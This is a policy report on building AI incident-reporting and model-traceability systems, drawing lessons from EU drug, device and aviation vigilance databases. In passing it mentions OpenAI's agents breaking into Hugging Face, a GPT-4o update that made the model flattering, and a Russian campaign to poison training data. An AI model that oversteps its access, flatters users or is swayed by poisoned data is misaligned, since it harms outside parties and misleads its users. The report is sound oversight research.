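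Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. An honest mistake in a tool that isn't high-risk may not be a breach, so the pharmacist and the engineer might not be protected. A rule like aviation's would bar the hospital and the firm from penalising them on the basis of a report, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

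Complete anonymity would make reports hard to investigate, because the model provider has to ask the firm what its software sent. Confidentiality would be enough, since the model provider needs to know which firm and which summary were involved, but not the engineer's name.

Staff also have to trust their employer to respect these rules. Unions help to run some of the American aviation programmes, but Wei and Heim note that the AI industry has almost no unions. Many hospitals have unions, so hospital staff may come to trust such a system sooner than engineers at AI companies do.

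## Can a shared database find patterns no single company sees?

A shared database can reveal patterns that individual companies miss, mainly because it shows how common a problem is with other companies' products. In 2025, EU regulators formally assessed 60 possible new drug risks, and about 85% of those assessments used data from the EU's shared database of side effects, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). The equivalent for medical devices isn't in full use yet, and AI models have nothing comparable. If the Lille hospital's report of a missing allergy reached the model provider, the provider could compare it with other complaints about its own model, but couldn't tell whether rival models leave out allergies just as often.

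### The three EU databases

| | EudraVigilance | EUDAMED's vigilance module | European Central Repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Medicines | Medical devices | Aircraft and aviation services |
| Who must submit reports | Licence holders and national authorities | Manufacturers, once the module is mandatory | National authorities and EASA, which pass on the reports they receive |
| Who can read them | Authorities in full, companies in part, the public in summary | Authorities, plus certification bodies for devices they certified, with some access for health professionals and the public | Authorities and accident investigators, with makers and others able to request data |
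| Standard vocabulary | MedDRA, a medical dictionary | Codes from IMDRF, a forum of device regulators | ADREP, a list of terms from the UN's aviation agency |

EudraVigilance received 1,765,581 reports in 2025 on medicines already on sale. These covered about 1.13 million cases, since an update to an existing case counts as another report. Companies sent 86% of the reports and national authorities sent the rest. Nearly two thirds described reactions outside the European Economic Area, so European regulators can spot a danger that first appears in America or Japan. Companies downloaded 6.4 million reports during the year, and a public website summarises the data for 4,525 active substances.

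The standard vocabulary lets software count reports of the same problem together even when they describe it in different words. MedDRA assigns "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" to the same term. Medicines also have many brand names, so EMA keeps a dictionary with 1.4 million product entries. EMA still had to correct the coding of 66,150 reports in 2025.

Four of EUDAMED's six modules have been mandatory since 28 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Welcome to the EUDAMED information centre*. They cover the registration of companies, the registration of devices and their identifiers, certificates and the bodies that issue them, and market surveillance by authorities. The vigilance module, which is meant to hold incident reports, is not mandatory, and the Austrian regulator BASG's page *EUDAMED* lists it as still under development. BSI, a company that certifies devices,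 wrote in December 2025 that the module was due to be declared functional in the third quarter of 2026, but this does not appear to have happened.

*Commission Decision (EU) 2025/2371* (2025) started a six-month transition period for the four mandatory modules on 27 November 2025, after which their use became compulsory. If the vigilance module gets the same transition period, manufacturers won't have to use it before June 2027. Until then they report to national authorities, so reports of one pump shutting down in Porto and another in Vienna may be in separate national systems.

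The trend reports that device makers must already file don't fill this gap. Under Article 88 of the MDR, each manufacturer looks for a rise in complaints about its own devices. A device that has always been worse than competing devices might never show a rise. French surgeons' reports about PIP's breast implants became alarming partly because other makers' implants ruptured less often.

Even when the vigilance module is ready, Article 92 of the MDR doesn't guarantee manufacturers access to reports about their rivals' devices beyond what the public can see, so the authorities would have to compare reports across manufacturers.

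The aviation repository contains all the reports that national authorities receive, on problems ranging from cracked pipes to confused radio calls. Regulation 376/2014 requires certain data fields in every report, with extra ones for aircraft, air navigation and airports. EASA uses the data to identify the main safety risks for each type of flying.

Aviation also has good figures on the number of flights. EASA's *Commercial Air Transport* counts 51 accidents and serious incidents among larger commercial aeroplanes in 2023, in 7.3 million flights, or about seven per million. The number of reports of minor events is harder to interpret, and EASA tracks it as an indicator of safety culture. An airline with twice as many reports as another may be more dangerous, or its staff may be more willing to report.

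### Finding an unusual share of reports

Drug regulators rarely know how many people have taken a medicine, so they check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about that medicine, compared with reports about other medicines. This is called disproportionality analysis.

Suppose a database contains 200 reports about a new tablet, of which 20 mention jaundice. It also has 100,000 reports about all other medicines, of which 500 mention jaundice.

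| | Jaundice | Any other reaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tablet | *a* = 20 | *b* = 180 | 200 |
| All other medicines | *c* = 500 | *d* = 99,500 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio, or PRR, divides one share by the other:

PRR = [*a*/(*a*+*b*)] / [*c*/(*c*+*d*)] = (20/200) / (500/100,000) = 0.10/0.005 = 20

Jaundice is 20 times as common in reports about the tablet as in reports about other medicines. At the rate for other medicines, about one of the tablet's 200 reports would be of jaundice.

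The tablet's maker knows *a* and *b* from its own files but needs the shared database for *c* and *d*. A company with many other products could compare the tablet with those, but one that sells only cancer drugs, for example, would get a misleading idea of which reactions are normal.

Small numbers can produce large ratios by chance. One jaundice report out of ten would also give a PRR of 20. A common rule of thumb therefore requires at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a statistical test showing that chance is an unlikely explanation. EMA's screening uses a similar measure, the reporting odds ratio, (*a*/*b*)/(*c*/*d*), which is about 22 here.

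Authorities run these comparisons routinely. In 2025 EMA produced 14,555 statistical summaries covering 2,799 active substances, about half of them in monthly runs and the rest every three or six months.

### What the ratio can't show

A PRR of 20 doesn't mean that the tablet makes jaundice 20 times as likely. The ratio would be the same whether the 20 patients were among 2,000 people who took the tablet or among two million. The ratio also doesn't show that the tablet caused the jaundice. If doctors mostly prescribe the tablet to people who already take large doses of painkillers, the painkillers may be damaging their livers.

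The ratio can also miss a medicine that causes more reactions of every kind. If the tablet caused ten times as many of each as its competitors, its mix of reactions would look normal and every PRR would be close to 1.

Duplicates and publicity distort the ratio further. Each row below changes one thing about the example.

| What changes | Jaundice share for the tablet | Jaundice share for other medicines | PRR |
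|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 of 200 | 500 of 100,000 | 20 |
| Both the company and an authority submit each of the tablet's jaundice cases | 40 of 220 | 500 of 100,000 | 36 |
| A news story prompts 30 more people to report jaundice after taking the tablet | 50 of 230 | 500 of 100,000 | 43 |
| A scandal over a different drug brings in 2,000 jaundice reports | 20 of 200 | 2,500 of 102,000 | 4 |

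The tablet is equally dangerous in all four rows. The last row shows an effect called masking, in which heavy reporting about one product makes a problem with another look ordinary. A joint group of EMA and national authorities has examined this effect of Covid-19 on the database.

Duplicates take a lot of work to remove. EMA checked 202,820 pairs of suspected duplicates in 2025 and created 106,666 merged reports. Some well-meaning companies have added to the problem by downloading reports from the database, tidying them up and sending them back without any new information about the patient, according to Citeline's *Pharma's Well-Intentioned 'Improvements' To ICSRs Causing Problems In EudraVigilance*.

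### From a statistic to a warning

Because of these weaknesses, regulators use a high ratio only to decide what to investigate. EMA's staff examined 1,201 potential signals in detail in 2025. About two thirds came from screening EudraVigilance, and most of the others came from medical journals. The staff closed 894 as unconvincing and sent 33 to the EU's drug safety committee. National authorities contributed another 27.

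By the end of the year, 26 of those 60 signals had led to a change in the product information for doctors and patients. Some of the reactions were minor, such as eyelash growth with the cancer drug afatinib. Others were serious, and reports of elderly people needing hospital treatment after a chikungunya vaccine led the European Commission to request a full review.

One signal concerned skin reactions around tattoos in people taking any of six related cancer drugs, which several companies sell. Each company had only some of the cases in its files, and a few might not have seemed worth pursuing. A fault that appears in several companies' AI models would be similarly hard for any one company to recognise.

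Giving companies access to the shared data has produced few confirmed findings. In February 2018, the EU began a pilot in which companies monitored EudraVigilance for selected substances and notified regulators of what they found. By the end of 2025, regulators had received 61 of these notifications, considered 13 valid and confirmed one.

The pilot covered a limited list of substances, and companies could raise concerns in other ways, such as in periodic reports. Regulators were also searching the same data and may often have found signals before companies did. Still, one confirmed signal in almost eight years suggests that the regulators' own searches were finding most of the signals. Since the 2025 amendment, companies no longer have to send separate notifications of the signals they validate.

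### Ranking single events

Disproportionality analysis needs many reports, and aviation authorities don't want to wait for 20 similar near-collisions. Since 2023 they have scored individual reports under the European Risk Classification Scheme. The score combines judgements of how bad an accident the event could have led to and how close it came to doing so.

The first judgement depends on the type of accident and the number of people at risk. For the second, the assessor considers which safety barriers were still in place, such as a cockpit warning or time for the crew to react. If a controller's mistake puts two full airliners on the same runway, and they miss each other only because one pilot looks up, the event scores very high, even if it is the first of its kind and nobody is hurt. A flat tyre on a parked aircraft scores low, however often it happens.

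The method works only if the assessor knows which barriers would hold. If an assessor had shared Boeing's belief that the MD-11's second lug would hold the engine on, they would have counted that lug as a barrier and scored the early reports too low. Statistics can partly compensate for this mistake, because a comparison with other parts might have shown that the bearing failed unusually often, whatever Boeing believed about the consequences.

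### AI incidents collected from the news

The best-known collections of AI failures rely mainly on public sources, not on mandatory company reports. The AI Incident Database is a public website run by a nonprofit. Anyone can submit an article about harm involving AI, and editors group articles that describe the same event. The database includes alleged harms as well as established ones. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

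The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news coverage. The monitor also shows a sharp rise in incidents since January 2025. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* treats both collections as signs of a trend, not complete counts. Some of the rise could come from journalists paying more attention to AI.

These collections are useful for learning what can go wrong, but they are too small and too selective for the statistics that drug regulators use. If 362 incidents were spread over 10 families of models and 20 types of failure, there would be an average of fewer than two for each combination. Journalists also prefer unusual stories, so they will report a deepfake of a politician but probably not an allergy missing from a hospital summary, unless the patient dies. Many articles don't name the model behind the product.

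Scoring individual events would therefore make more sense for AI for now. The Lille case would score high from the first report, because the reaction could have killed the patient and the doctor had already relied on the summary. An invented quotation in a marketing email would normally score low.

Governments have started to agree on what a report should contain. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 items on matters such as the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. Countries that used it could combine their records more easily, but it doesn't oblige anyone to report.

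*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) argues for a dedicated adverse event system for AI, modelled on those in healthcare and transport. Many risks depend on how people use a model, the paper argues, so tests before release can't find them all. Developers and downstream users would both submit structured reports. To work, the system would have to give people reasons to report, handle large numbers of reports and connect to government systems.

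### An exchange without a NASA

In 2026 the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, published a proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. A working group of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry body, drafted it. Companies would use the exchange to tell each other what went wrong, mainly in security incidents, and some findings might later become public. Governments and standards bodies could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

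*Safe for Whom?*, a CircleID opinion piece by the pilot and former UN official Gabriel Accascina, compares SAFE with NASA's confidential reporting system for American aviation. Accascina used that system after he misheard a controller and flew into restricted airspace. Another radio call had drowned out part of the message, so "remain clear" sounded like "cleared". Nobody was hurt, but another pilot could have misheard the same phrase with worse results.

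NASA's analysts read each report and can phone the pilot for details. They then remove anything that identifies the pilot and add the report to a database that anyone can search. NASA also alerts the aviation regulator to urgent hazards and publishes lessons in a free bulletin called *Callback*.

If a pilot files a report on an unintentional violation within ten days, the regulator will generally not impose a penalty, even if it learns of the violation in another way. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

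Accascina's main criticism is that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, a public body that neither regulates the companies nor competes with them. Founding members would shape the definition of an incident and the publication rules before others had much influence. They might also treat embarrassment to a company as a safety reason for keeping a case secret. Accascina suggests keeping reports confidential and making the lessons public by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions. Public institutions such as the OECD would help design the categories without seeing confidential reports.

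A reader, Justin Philip Flores, raised a harder problem in a comment on the article. Pilots report to NASA partly because doing so protects them from penalties, and lawmakers may not want to offer AI companies the same protection. Air traffic controllers can also see an aircraft on radar even if its pilot reports nothing, while outsiders often can't see what an AI company's systems have done. For example, Hugging Face had contained the break-in by OpenAI's agents by 16 July 2026, but OpenAI didn't disclose its part until 21 July. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least create a common record where none exists.

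A public host matters most when people can choose whether to report. Most reports in EudraVigilance come from companies that must file them, so those companies don't need to trust EMA the way a pilot needs to trust NASA. An engineer at an AI company who wants to describe a colleague's mistake is more like the pilot. SAFE would rely on voluntary reports from competing companies, so it would need a trusted host more than a compulsory database would.

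### Harm that appears only in the total

Some AI failures look minor in individual reports and serious only when the reports are combined. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs international attention and applies them to ten cases. Under these criteria, five cases needed international coordination, two needed an alert, and three were screened out.

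The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. They worked less well for the sexualised images that users of xAI's Grok made of real people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might rate two or three on a five-point severity scale, and the case qualified only because one criterion groups incidents that share a cause.

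European financial law requires banks and other financial firms to combine computer failures that have the same root cause when deciding whether to report them. The EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier models have no such rule.

Other harms have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. No particular conversation marks the start of an incident, and the estimate doesn't show how many of these people would have been unwell without using ChatGPT. Gomez and colleagues propose tracking such rates continuously and investigating abnormal changes, as banks do with fraud losses. With about 700 million weekly users, a rise from 0.07% to 0.10% would mean another 210,000 people showing possible signs.

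A shared database could find patterns across companies only if they measured the same thing. OpenAI counts signs of mental illness, while Anthropic has measured how often conversations could undermine a person's independence. Nobody can add these figures together or tell from them which company's users are worse off. A company could also change its rate by changing its definition.

The stress test is small, and the team that wrote the criteria also judged the results. It also treats severity somewhat inconsistently. The paper reports that the Grok case passed the severity threshold of level 4 once the images were grouped, but also that the case didn't reach level 4 in any single category of harm. Another team might have scored it differently. The lack of any rule for combining incidents is easier to verify, because anyone can check the laws.

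*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* found the same gap across the twenty jurisdictions it covers. None of their reporting duties requires anyone to combine reports from different providers or compare their models. The closest is a provision for one regulator to keep an overall view of the AI that firms in its sector use, based on voluntary reports. If several companies' models all began leaving allergies out of summaries, no public body would be specifically responsible for noticing the pattern.

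Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, the Commission will have incident reports about both those systems and models with systemic risk. It could compare the two sets of reports without a new law, although the Act doesn't require it to. The reports would still leave out most failures of ordinary chatbots and office tools.

Even a complete database of companies' reports would miss some patterns. One of the ten cases was a Russian network that published propaganda so that AI companies would use it to train their models. Journalists, intelligence agencies and independent auditors uncovered the wider campaign behind it. Gomez and colleagues conclude that pooling the AI companies' data would not have revealed it.

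### What an AI database would need

AI lacks four things that the older databases have or are building. Each poses technical problems, but the legal and commercial obstacles are mostly larger.

| Missing element | Technical difficulty | Legal or commercial difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Standard terms for failures | Moderate. Experts have to write a list that stays useful as models change | Competing companies have to use the same list |
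| Model and version in each report | Low if software records them automatically | Downstream providers may want to keep their supplier secret |
| Usage figures | Low for models on the provider's servers, high for downloaded models | Companies treat detailed usage as a trade secret |
| Trusted host | Low | Somebody has to pay for it, give it access to reports and make it responsible for analysing them |

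Usage figures are easy to overlook because the PRR is calculated without them. Suppose a shared database has 300 reports about one model, 30 of which describe something missing from a summary, and 20,000 reports about other models, 200 of which describe the same failure. The PRR is 10, which looks alarming.

But perhaps hospitals use this model mainly for summaries, while people use the others for many tasks, such as coding and homework. Among reports about summarising tools alone, omissions might account for 30 of 60 for this model and 180 of 400 for the others. The PRR would then fall to 1.1. If this model wrote 6 million summaries and the others wrote 12 million, users reported 5 omissions per million summaries for this model and 15 per million for the others. The model that looked ten times worse may be the safer choice, unless its users are less likely to notice or report omissions.

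A provider that runs a model on its own servers can count requests far more accurately than a drug company can count the people who take its medicines. The model provider may not know what each request was for, so the downstream provider would have to supply the number of summaries. Drug companies already give regulators sales figures and estimates of patient numbers in their periodic reports. A law could similarly require AI companies to submit usage figures in confidence. For models that people download and run themselves, any figure would be a rough estimate.

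A suspicious pattern in a shared database is easier to test for AI than for medicines. Regulators can't give a drug to a thousand patients just to see whether it causes liver failure, but testers could give a thousand invented medical records to several models and count the allergies each one leaves out. This would show fairly quickly whether a high ratio reflected a real difference between the models. The testers would need access to the right versions, and they would have to repeat the test with the downstream provider's instructions in case those caused the omissions.

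The host is the hardest of the four to find. The AI Office can demand information but also enforces the rules, so companies and their staff may volunteer little. The OECD has experience with definitions but can't compel a company to report. An industry exchange could start sooner than either, but its members would control what outsiders learn. EMA's position is easier because the law requires companies to send it reports and makes the agency and national authorities responsible for searching them. No AI body yet has both mandatory reports of failures across different companies' products and a legal duty to search them.

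## Can a failure be traced to the model inside a product?

Investigators can trace an AI failure to a model if someone recorded which model version produced the faulty answer. EU law doesn't clearly require that record, and the model's name in an advertisement is a poor substitute. In aviation, better records made it possible for airlines to modify almost all of about 6,000 suspect Airbus jets within three days of a warning in November 2025.

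Tracing back means starting with a failed product and looking for the component responsible, such as the battery in the Porto infusion pump. Tracing forward means starting with a faulty component and looking for every product that contains it, such as the other pumps with batteries from the same batch.

### Batches, device identifiers and part histories

Biological medicines like heparin come from living sources such as cells or animal tissue, and small changes in production can alter how they work. EU Directive 2001/83/EC therefore requires member states to take steps to identify the name and batch number of a biological medicine when somebody reports a suspected side effect. The batch number identifies the production run, and the company's shipping records show which wholesalers received that batch, though a pharmacy may not know which patient got which packet.

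Medical devices have a two-part unique device identifier. On the Porto pump, the device part identifies the manufacturer and the type of pump, and the production part identifies the individual pump or its batch. For software, a change that affects safety, performance or the interpretation of data requires a new device part, while a minor fix requires only a new production part.

Each trader must be able to tell an authority who supplied a device and which company or hospital received it, so the authority can follow the pump from one company to the next. But traders have to store device identifiers mainly for the highest-risk implants, so a distributor may know that it sold the Porto hospital 12 pumps without knowing which 12. The identifier also doesn't show which battery the pump contains. Only the pump company's production records can connect a pump's serial number to a batch of batteries.

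Aircraft parts have the fullest records. According to Aviation Week's *Unapproved Aircraft Parts May Be More Of A Problem Than You Realize*, a part on sale comes with an authorised release certificate, which certifies its condition. Some parts, such as the disks inside an engine, must leave service after a fixed number of flights or hours. The UK CAA's *M.A.305 Aircraft continuing airworthiness record system*, the British version of an EU rule, requires a service history for each of these parts. Sofema Online's *EASA Changes to the Requirements for Continuing Airworthiness Records (CAW)* explains that the history covers every time the part enters or leaves service, and identifies it by part number and serial number. The part number identifies the design, and the serial number the individual part.

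Two problems with Airbus jets show why serial numbers matter. In late 2025 Airbus found that some fuselage panels were too thick or too thin. The panels had no serial numbers, so Airbus said all 628 aircraft that might have the faulty panels needed checks, according to Business Today (2025). For the other problem, in a part that supports the landing gear, EASA's *Wings* (2026) could list the suspect parts by serial number.

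### The Airbus A320 recall

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 was cruising from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The autopilot corrected the dive after four or five seconds, according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people suffered minor injuries and the crew diverted to Tampa (NTSB Reports (2025)).

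JetBlue's technical staff used the flight data to trace the problem to one of the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers, which help control its pitch and roll. The airline's report to the American regulator, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* (2025), names the computer and records that mechanics replaced it. The manufacturer, Thales, then examined the computers in the presence of American investigators. Thales said that the software concerned was not its responsibility, according to The National's *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025).

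Airbus concluded that a type of computer called ELAC B was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104. The same computer with earlier software was unaffected, and so was another type, ELAC E, according to Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025). FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reports that L104 was an update meant to protect against loss of control in flight. The remedy was to go back to the previous version, L103+.

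Airbus sent its alert to more than 350 operators on 28 November, while about 3,000 A320-family jets were in the air (RTHK, *Flight disruption looms after massive A320 recall*, 2025). The same day, EASA required airlines to complete the work before each affected aircraft's next passenger flight.

To find the affected aircraft, airlines first looked up modification numbers, which are codes for changes to an aircraft's design. Older models needed the fix only if they also had certain wing features. A mechanic then read the part number of each computer. EASA's *Flight Controls* (2026) lists two part numbers for computers with L104 and two for computers with L103+, so the mechanic could tell from the number which software was installed.

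The alert did not list the affected jets by serial number, and airlines at first struggled to work out how many they had. Engineers took about a day to identify the individual aircraft, according to Dawn's *Airbus says most of its recalled 6,000 A320 jets now modified* (2025). Industry sources said Airbus did not know in real time which software each aircraft had, because airlines' reports reached it with a delay. CTV News reported that American Airlines first estimated that 340 of its 480 A320s needed the fix, while Gulf News gave the number as 209.

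By 1 December fewer than 100 aircraft still needed work (Airbus, 2025). It had taken 29 days to find the suspect component and three to deal with nearly all the aircraft that contained it. Most aircraft needed only a software change, but some older ones needed new computers.

Because of the records, many aircraft also needed no work. The American directive covered 2,007 jets, but only about 550 had the affected configuration, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026). The FAA estimated that each of those would need three hours of work, or $255 in labour.

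### Sixty thousand parts with forged papers

Tracing depends on honest records. From January 2019 to July 2023, the British company AOG Technics sold more than 60,000 engine parts with forged release certificates. Its director, Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, altered genuine certificates on his home computer and invented shipping records and employees, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*. Most of the parts were for the CFM56, the world's most widely used commercial aircraft engine.

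The fraud ended when an airline asked the engine manufacturer Safran whether the certificate for one part was genuine. Safran recognised it as a fake and alerted the authorities. In February 2026, a court sentenced Zamora to four years and eight months in prison.

Airlines and repair shops then had to find the parts. CFM, the engine's maker, reviewed all 587 of its outside material suppliers and found four cases in which AOG parts had entered its own facilities, according to FlightGlobal. By then the industry had identified 126 engines with parts from AOG. Buyers could search for AOG's name, but they could not learn a part's true origin from the forged papers.

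A coalition of aviation companies responded by recommending digital certificates with electronic signatures, which are much harder to forge. Boeing began a trial with a large airline customer, according to GE Aerospace. A signature proves who issued a certificate and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the part in the box is the one the certificate describes.

Criminals can also misuse genuine parts. In January 2026 somebody impersonated a firm that was supposed to destroy scrapped engine parts and diverted 12 containers of them. EASA's *Theft of Turbofan Engine Parts before Mutilation* lists the parts by part number and serial number, so buyers can check whether a part they are offered is one of them.

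### Why the model's name isn't enough

An AI product has no part that a mechanic can remove and identify. In the Lille case, where a tool left a penicillin allergy out of a patient's summary, the Estonian firm behind the tool may know only the name of the model it pays for. That name can be misleading for several reasons.

Model providers often let customers select a model by a general name that always refers to the newest version. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more flattering, and began to withdraw it three days later. Users saw the name GPT-4o throughout. A person who complained in May about a conversation from April would have been complaining about a version no longer in use.

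A product can also switch between models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025 with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each question. Downstream providers can build their own routers, for instance to send easy requests to a cheaper supplier.

Knowing the exact model version may not be enough to trace a failure, because the servers running the model can also be at fault. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that three infrastructure bugs had made some of Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. One bug sent requests to the wrong type of server, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to one model. Two customers using the same version at the same time could therefore have got different results.

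| What can vary | Who normally knows | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Version behind a general name | Model provider | Exact version name |
| Model chosen by a router | Whoever runs the router | Name of the model that actually answered |
| Fine-tuning | Company that did it | Name of the new version and of the original model |
| System prompt, the downstream provider's standing instructions to the model | Downstream provider | Number for each set of instructions |
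| Filters added around the model | Downstream provider | Version of the filter |
| Servers | Model provider or cloud company | Request number |
| Downloaded copy of the weights | Company running it | Digital fingerprint of the file |

The fingerprint in the last row is a short code calculated from the model file. Identical copies produce the same code, so it can prove that a company is running an exact copy of published weights. But fine-tuning or compressing the model changes the code completely. The original model can't be identified from the new code, so the company has to record separately which model it started from.

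### What documentation exists for AI

The EU's Code of Practice includes a form on which signatories record a model's name and public versions, evidence of authenticity such as a fingerprint, and, if the model is a modification, the name of the original. They also record the types of AI system the model can go into, but not the actual products that contain it. Even if the form included products, a provider could list only those it knew about, so OpenAI could not have listed the Alilo toy rabbit.

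A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a piece of software. Two widely used formats now have fields for AI: CycloneDX added them in 2023, and SPDX added them in version 3 in 2024. Both can record a model's name, version, supplier and fingerprint, and the model it was derived from. If every downstream provider had such a list, each could check its own products for the affected model when a model provider announced a fault.

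These lists suit components that stay the same until the next release. A correct list for the Lille tool might become wrong the next day, when the model provider moves the general name to a new version. If the provider offers a fixed version, the firm can avoid this by using it until it is retired.

From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of many digital products to draw up a software bill of materials, but not to publish it. This list must cover at least the main components, which would probably include a model installed in the product but not one that the product reaches over the internet.

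The AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, and their providers and deployers will generally have to store these for at least six months. The general rule on what the logs must contain doesn't mention the model's version. A supplier of recruitment software could therefore keep a detailed log that omits the version, even though its model provider needs it to trace a failure.

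AI agents pose a further problem because they act on other companies' websites, and the owners of those sites may not know whose agents are acting. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose an identifier for each running copy of an agent, with links to information about it. They also propose ways to connect an agent to a legally responsible person or company, whose identity could stay hidden from the public. They acknowledge that these identifiers are useful only if other parties recognise them, and that people can strip identifying data from content.

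Some companies have started to adopt parts of this. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, adds a cryptographic signature to its web requests, so a website can verify which service sent them. That would help the website's owner complain to the right company, but the signature doesn't identify the model version.

Ordinary products show much less sign of progress. In the toy cases of 2025 and 2026, outsiders had to guess which model was in a toy from advertising and company statements. Formats for a better record existed before PIRG bought its talking bear, so the main obstacle is that nobody has to use them.

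### The smallest useful record

Five items, saved each time the product uses a model, would be enough to start an investigation.

| Item | Invented entry for the Lille summary | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Time and request number | 1 March 2027, 09:14, request 58213 | The model provider can find the same request in its own records |
| Product and release | Summary tool, release 4.2 | The firm can find other outputs from the same software |
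| Exact model version | Version of 15 February 2027 | The model provider can find other customers |
| Configuration number | Set 31 | The firm can find the instructions and filters it used |
| Host | Name of the cloud reseller | Investigators know whose servers to ask about |

For a downloaded model, the fingerprint of the weights would replace the version name. If the company had altered the model, the name of the original would also be included.

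The model provider would have to return the exact model version with every answer, since the downstream provider can't work it out otherwise. A company that runs a router would have to pass on the name of the model that answered. If a complaint arrived, the downstream provider could attach its record of the model and version to any report it had to forward.

The request number also offers some protection against false claims. Safran exposed AOG Technics by checking a certificate against its own records. A model provider could check a request number the same way, and an invented one would not match any record. If Alilo had supplied a request number from its toy rabbit, OpenAI could have looked it up instead of searching for activity from Alilo's domain.

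The record doesn't contain the patient's notes or the summary. The hospital could still use the time of the request to link the record to a patient, so data protection rules may apply. But companies could keep the record much longer than the text, which would help when complaints take months to arrive. The model provider would also have to keep a working copy of each retired version. Otherwise, it would know which version wrote the Lille summary but couldn't test that version.

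### From one missing allergy to every affected product

Suppose the Estonian firm changed its instructions on 1 February 2027 to tell the model to list only current problems. On 15 February the model provider released a new version under the same general name. The hospital's complaint reached the provider on 5 March with the record attached.

The provider writes 1,000 fictional patient records, each 60 pages long and containing one allergy. It then summarises them with both versions of the model and both sets of instructions. The figures in this example are invented.

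| Allergies missing from 1,000 summaries | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model version | 4 | 6 |
| New model version | 5 | 80 |

Neither the new version nor the new instructions do much harm alone. The new version leaves out 8% of allergies only when used with the new instructions, just as the suspect Airbus software was a problem only on one type of computer. The provider would have found nothing wrong if it had tested the new version with its own standard instructions.

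The provider withdraws the new version on 8 March and starts to trace forward. Its records show that 5,000 direct customers used that version, and its resellers have another 2,000. It doesn't know what most of them built, so it warns all 7,000 and describes the type of instruction that triggers the fault. Each customer searches its own products, and perhaps 40 have one that summarises long medical records under similar instructions.

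The Estonian firm's tool has written 600 summaries a day since 1 September 2026, or 112,800 in total. The record narrows the search:

- 12,600 summaries came from the new version, which was in use for 21 days.
- About 1,260 of these were of very long records, if one record in ten is that long.
- About 126 of those patients have a recorded allergy, if one patient in ten has one.

Hospitals can pick out these 126 patients by computer and check their summaries by hand. At a rate of 8%, about 10 summaries will be missing an allergy. If the firm had recorded only the model's general name, it would need the provider's release dates to narrow the search. That would work if every customer had switched at once, but providers sometimes introduce a new version gradually.

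Customers who fine-tuned the new version need separate tests, because their training may have removed the fault or made it worse.

### Finding the model doesn't prove that it was to blame

More than seven months after the A320 recall began, EASA still called the computer's malfunction a "possible contributing factor" in the JetBlue dive. Tracing had identified the computer and software on the aircraft, but it couldn't show that solar radiation had corrupted the data that day.

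Airbus and the regulators acted anyway because the worst outcome was an aircraft breaking up in flight, and the fix usually took a few hours. The same reasoning often favours withdrawing a suspect model version before anyone has proved the cause. But the older version may have faults that the new one was meant to correct. Airlines that went back to L103+ gave up an update designed to improve safety.

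A popular model will be in many failed products by coincidence. If 60% of medical summary tools use the same model, it should be in about 12 of every 20 tools that fail, even if it is no worse than its rivals. Pooling reports and comparing failure rates between versions gives better evidence than counting how often a model is named.

Investigators can also repeat the request, but a single attempt proves little because the same model can answer the same question differently. If a fault appears in 8% of attempts, the chance that none of ten attempts shows it is 0.92¹⁰, or 43%. It takes 36 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. Investigators also need the original text and instructions, which the small record doesn't contain, so they must request both from the downstream provider before it deletes them.

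### Secrecy, cost and open models

Some downstream providers don't want competitors to know which model they use. They could reveal it only to investigators and the model provider, much as device traders must identify their suppliers to an authority that asks. The configuration number doesn't disclose the instructions behind it. A reseller that fears losing its customers to the model provider could send them the warning itself instead of sharing its customer list.

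Storing the records costs very little. At 300 bytes each, 50 million records fill 15 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. The six-person firm in Estonia would mainly pay for programming, which would probably take a few days if its supplier already returns the version and request number. Keeping retired models costs the provider more, but it can store the files cheaply and load them onto expensive servers only for an investigation.

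Models with published weights are harder to trace, and even a register of downloads would miss copies that people pass on. The provider can still trace a fault forward to the companies using the weights if those companies keep their own records. It could publish a warning with the fingerprints of the affected files, and each company could check whether it had any of those files. Airbus did something similar when it sent out an alert without serial numbers and left airlines to identify which of their aircraft were affected.

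A company that modified the weights would have to search by the original model's name, and a company with no record of that name might not realise that the warning applies to it. Customers could protect themselves by asking for the record before they buy. A hospital can refuse a summary tool if its maker can't say which model it uses, just as an airline can refuse an engine part without a valid certificate.
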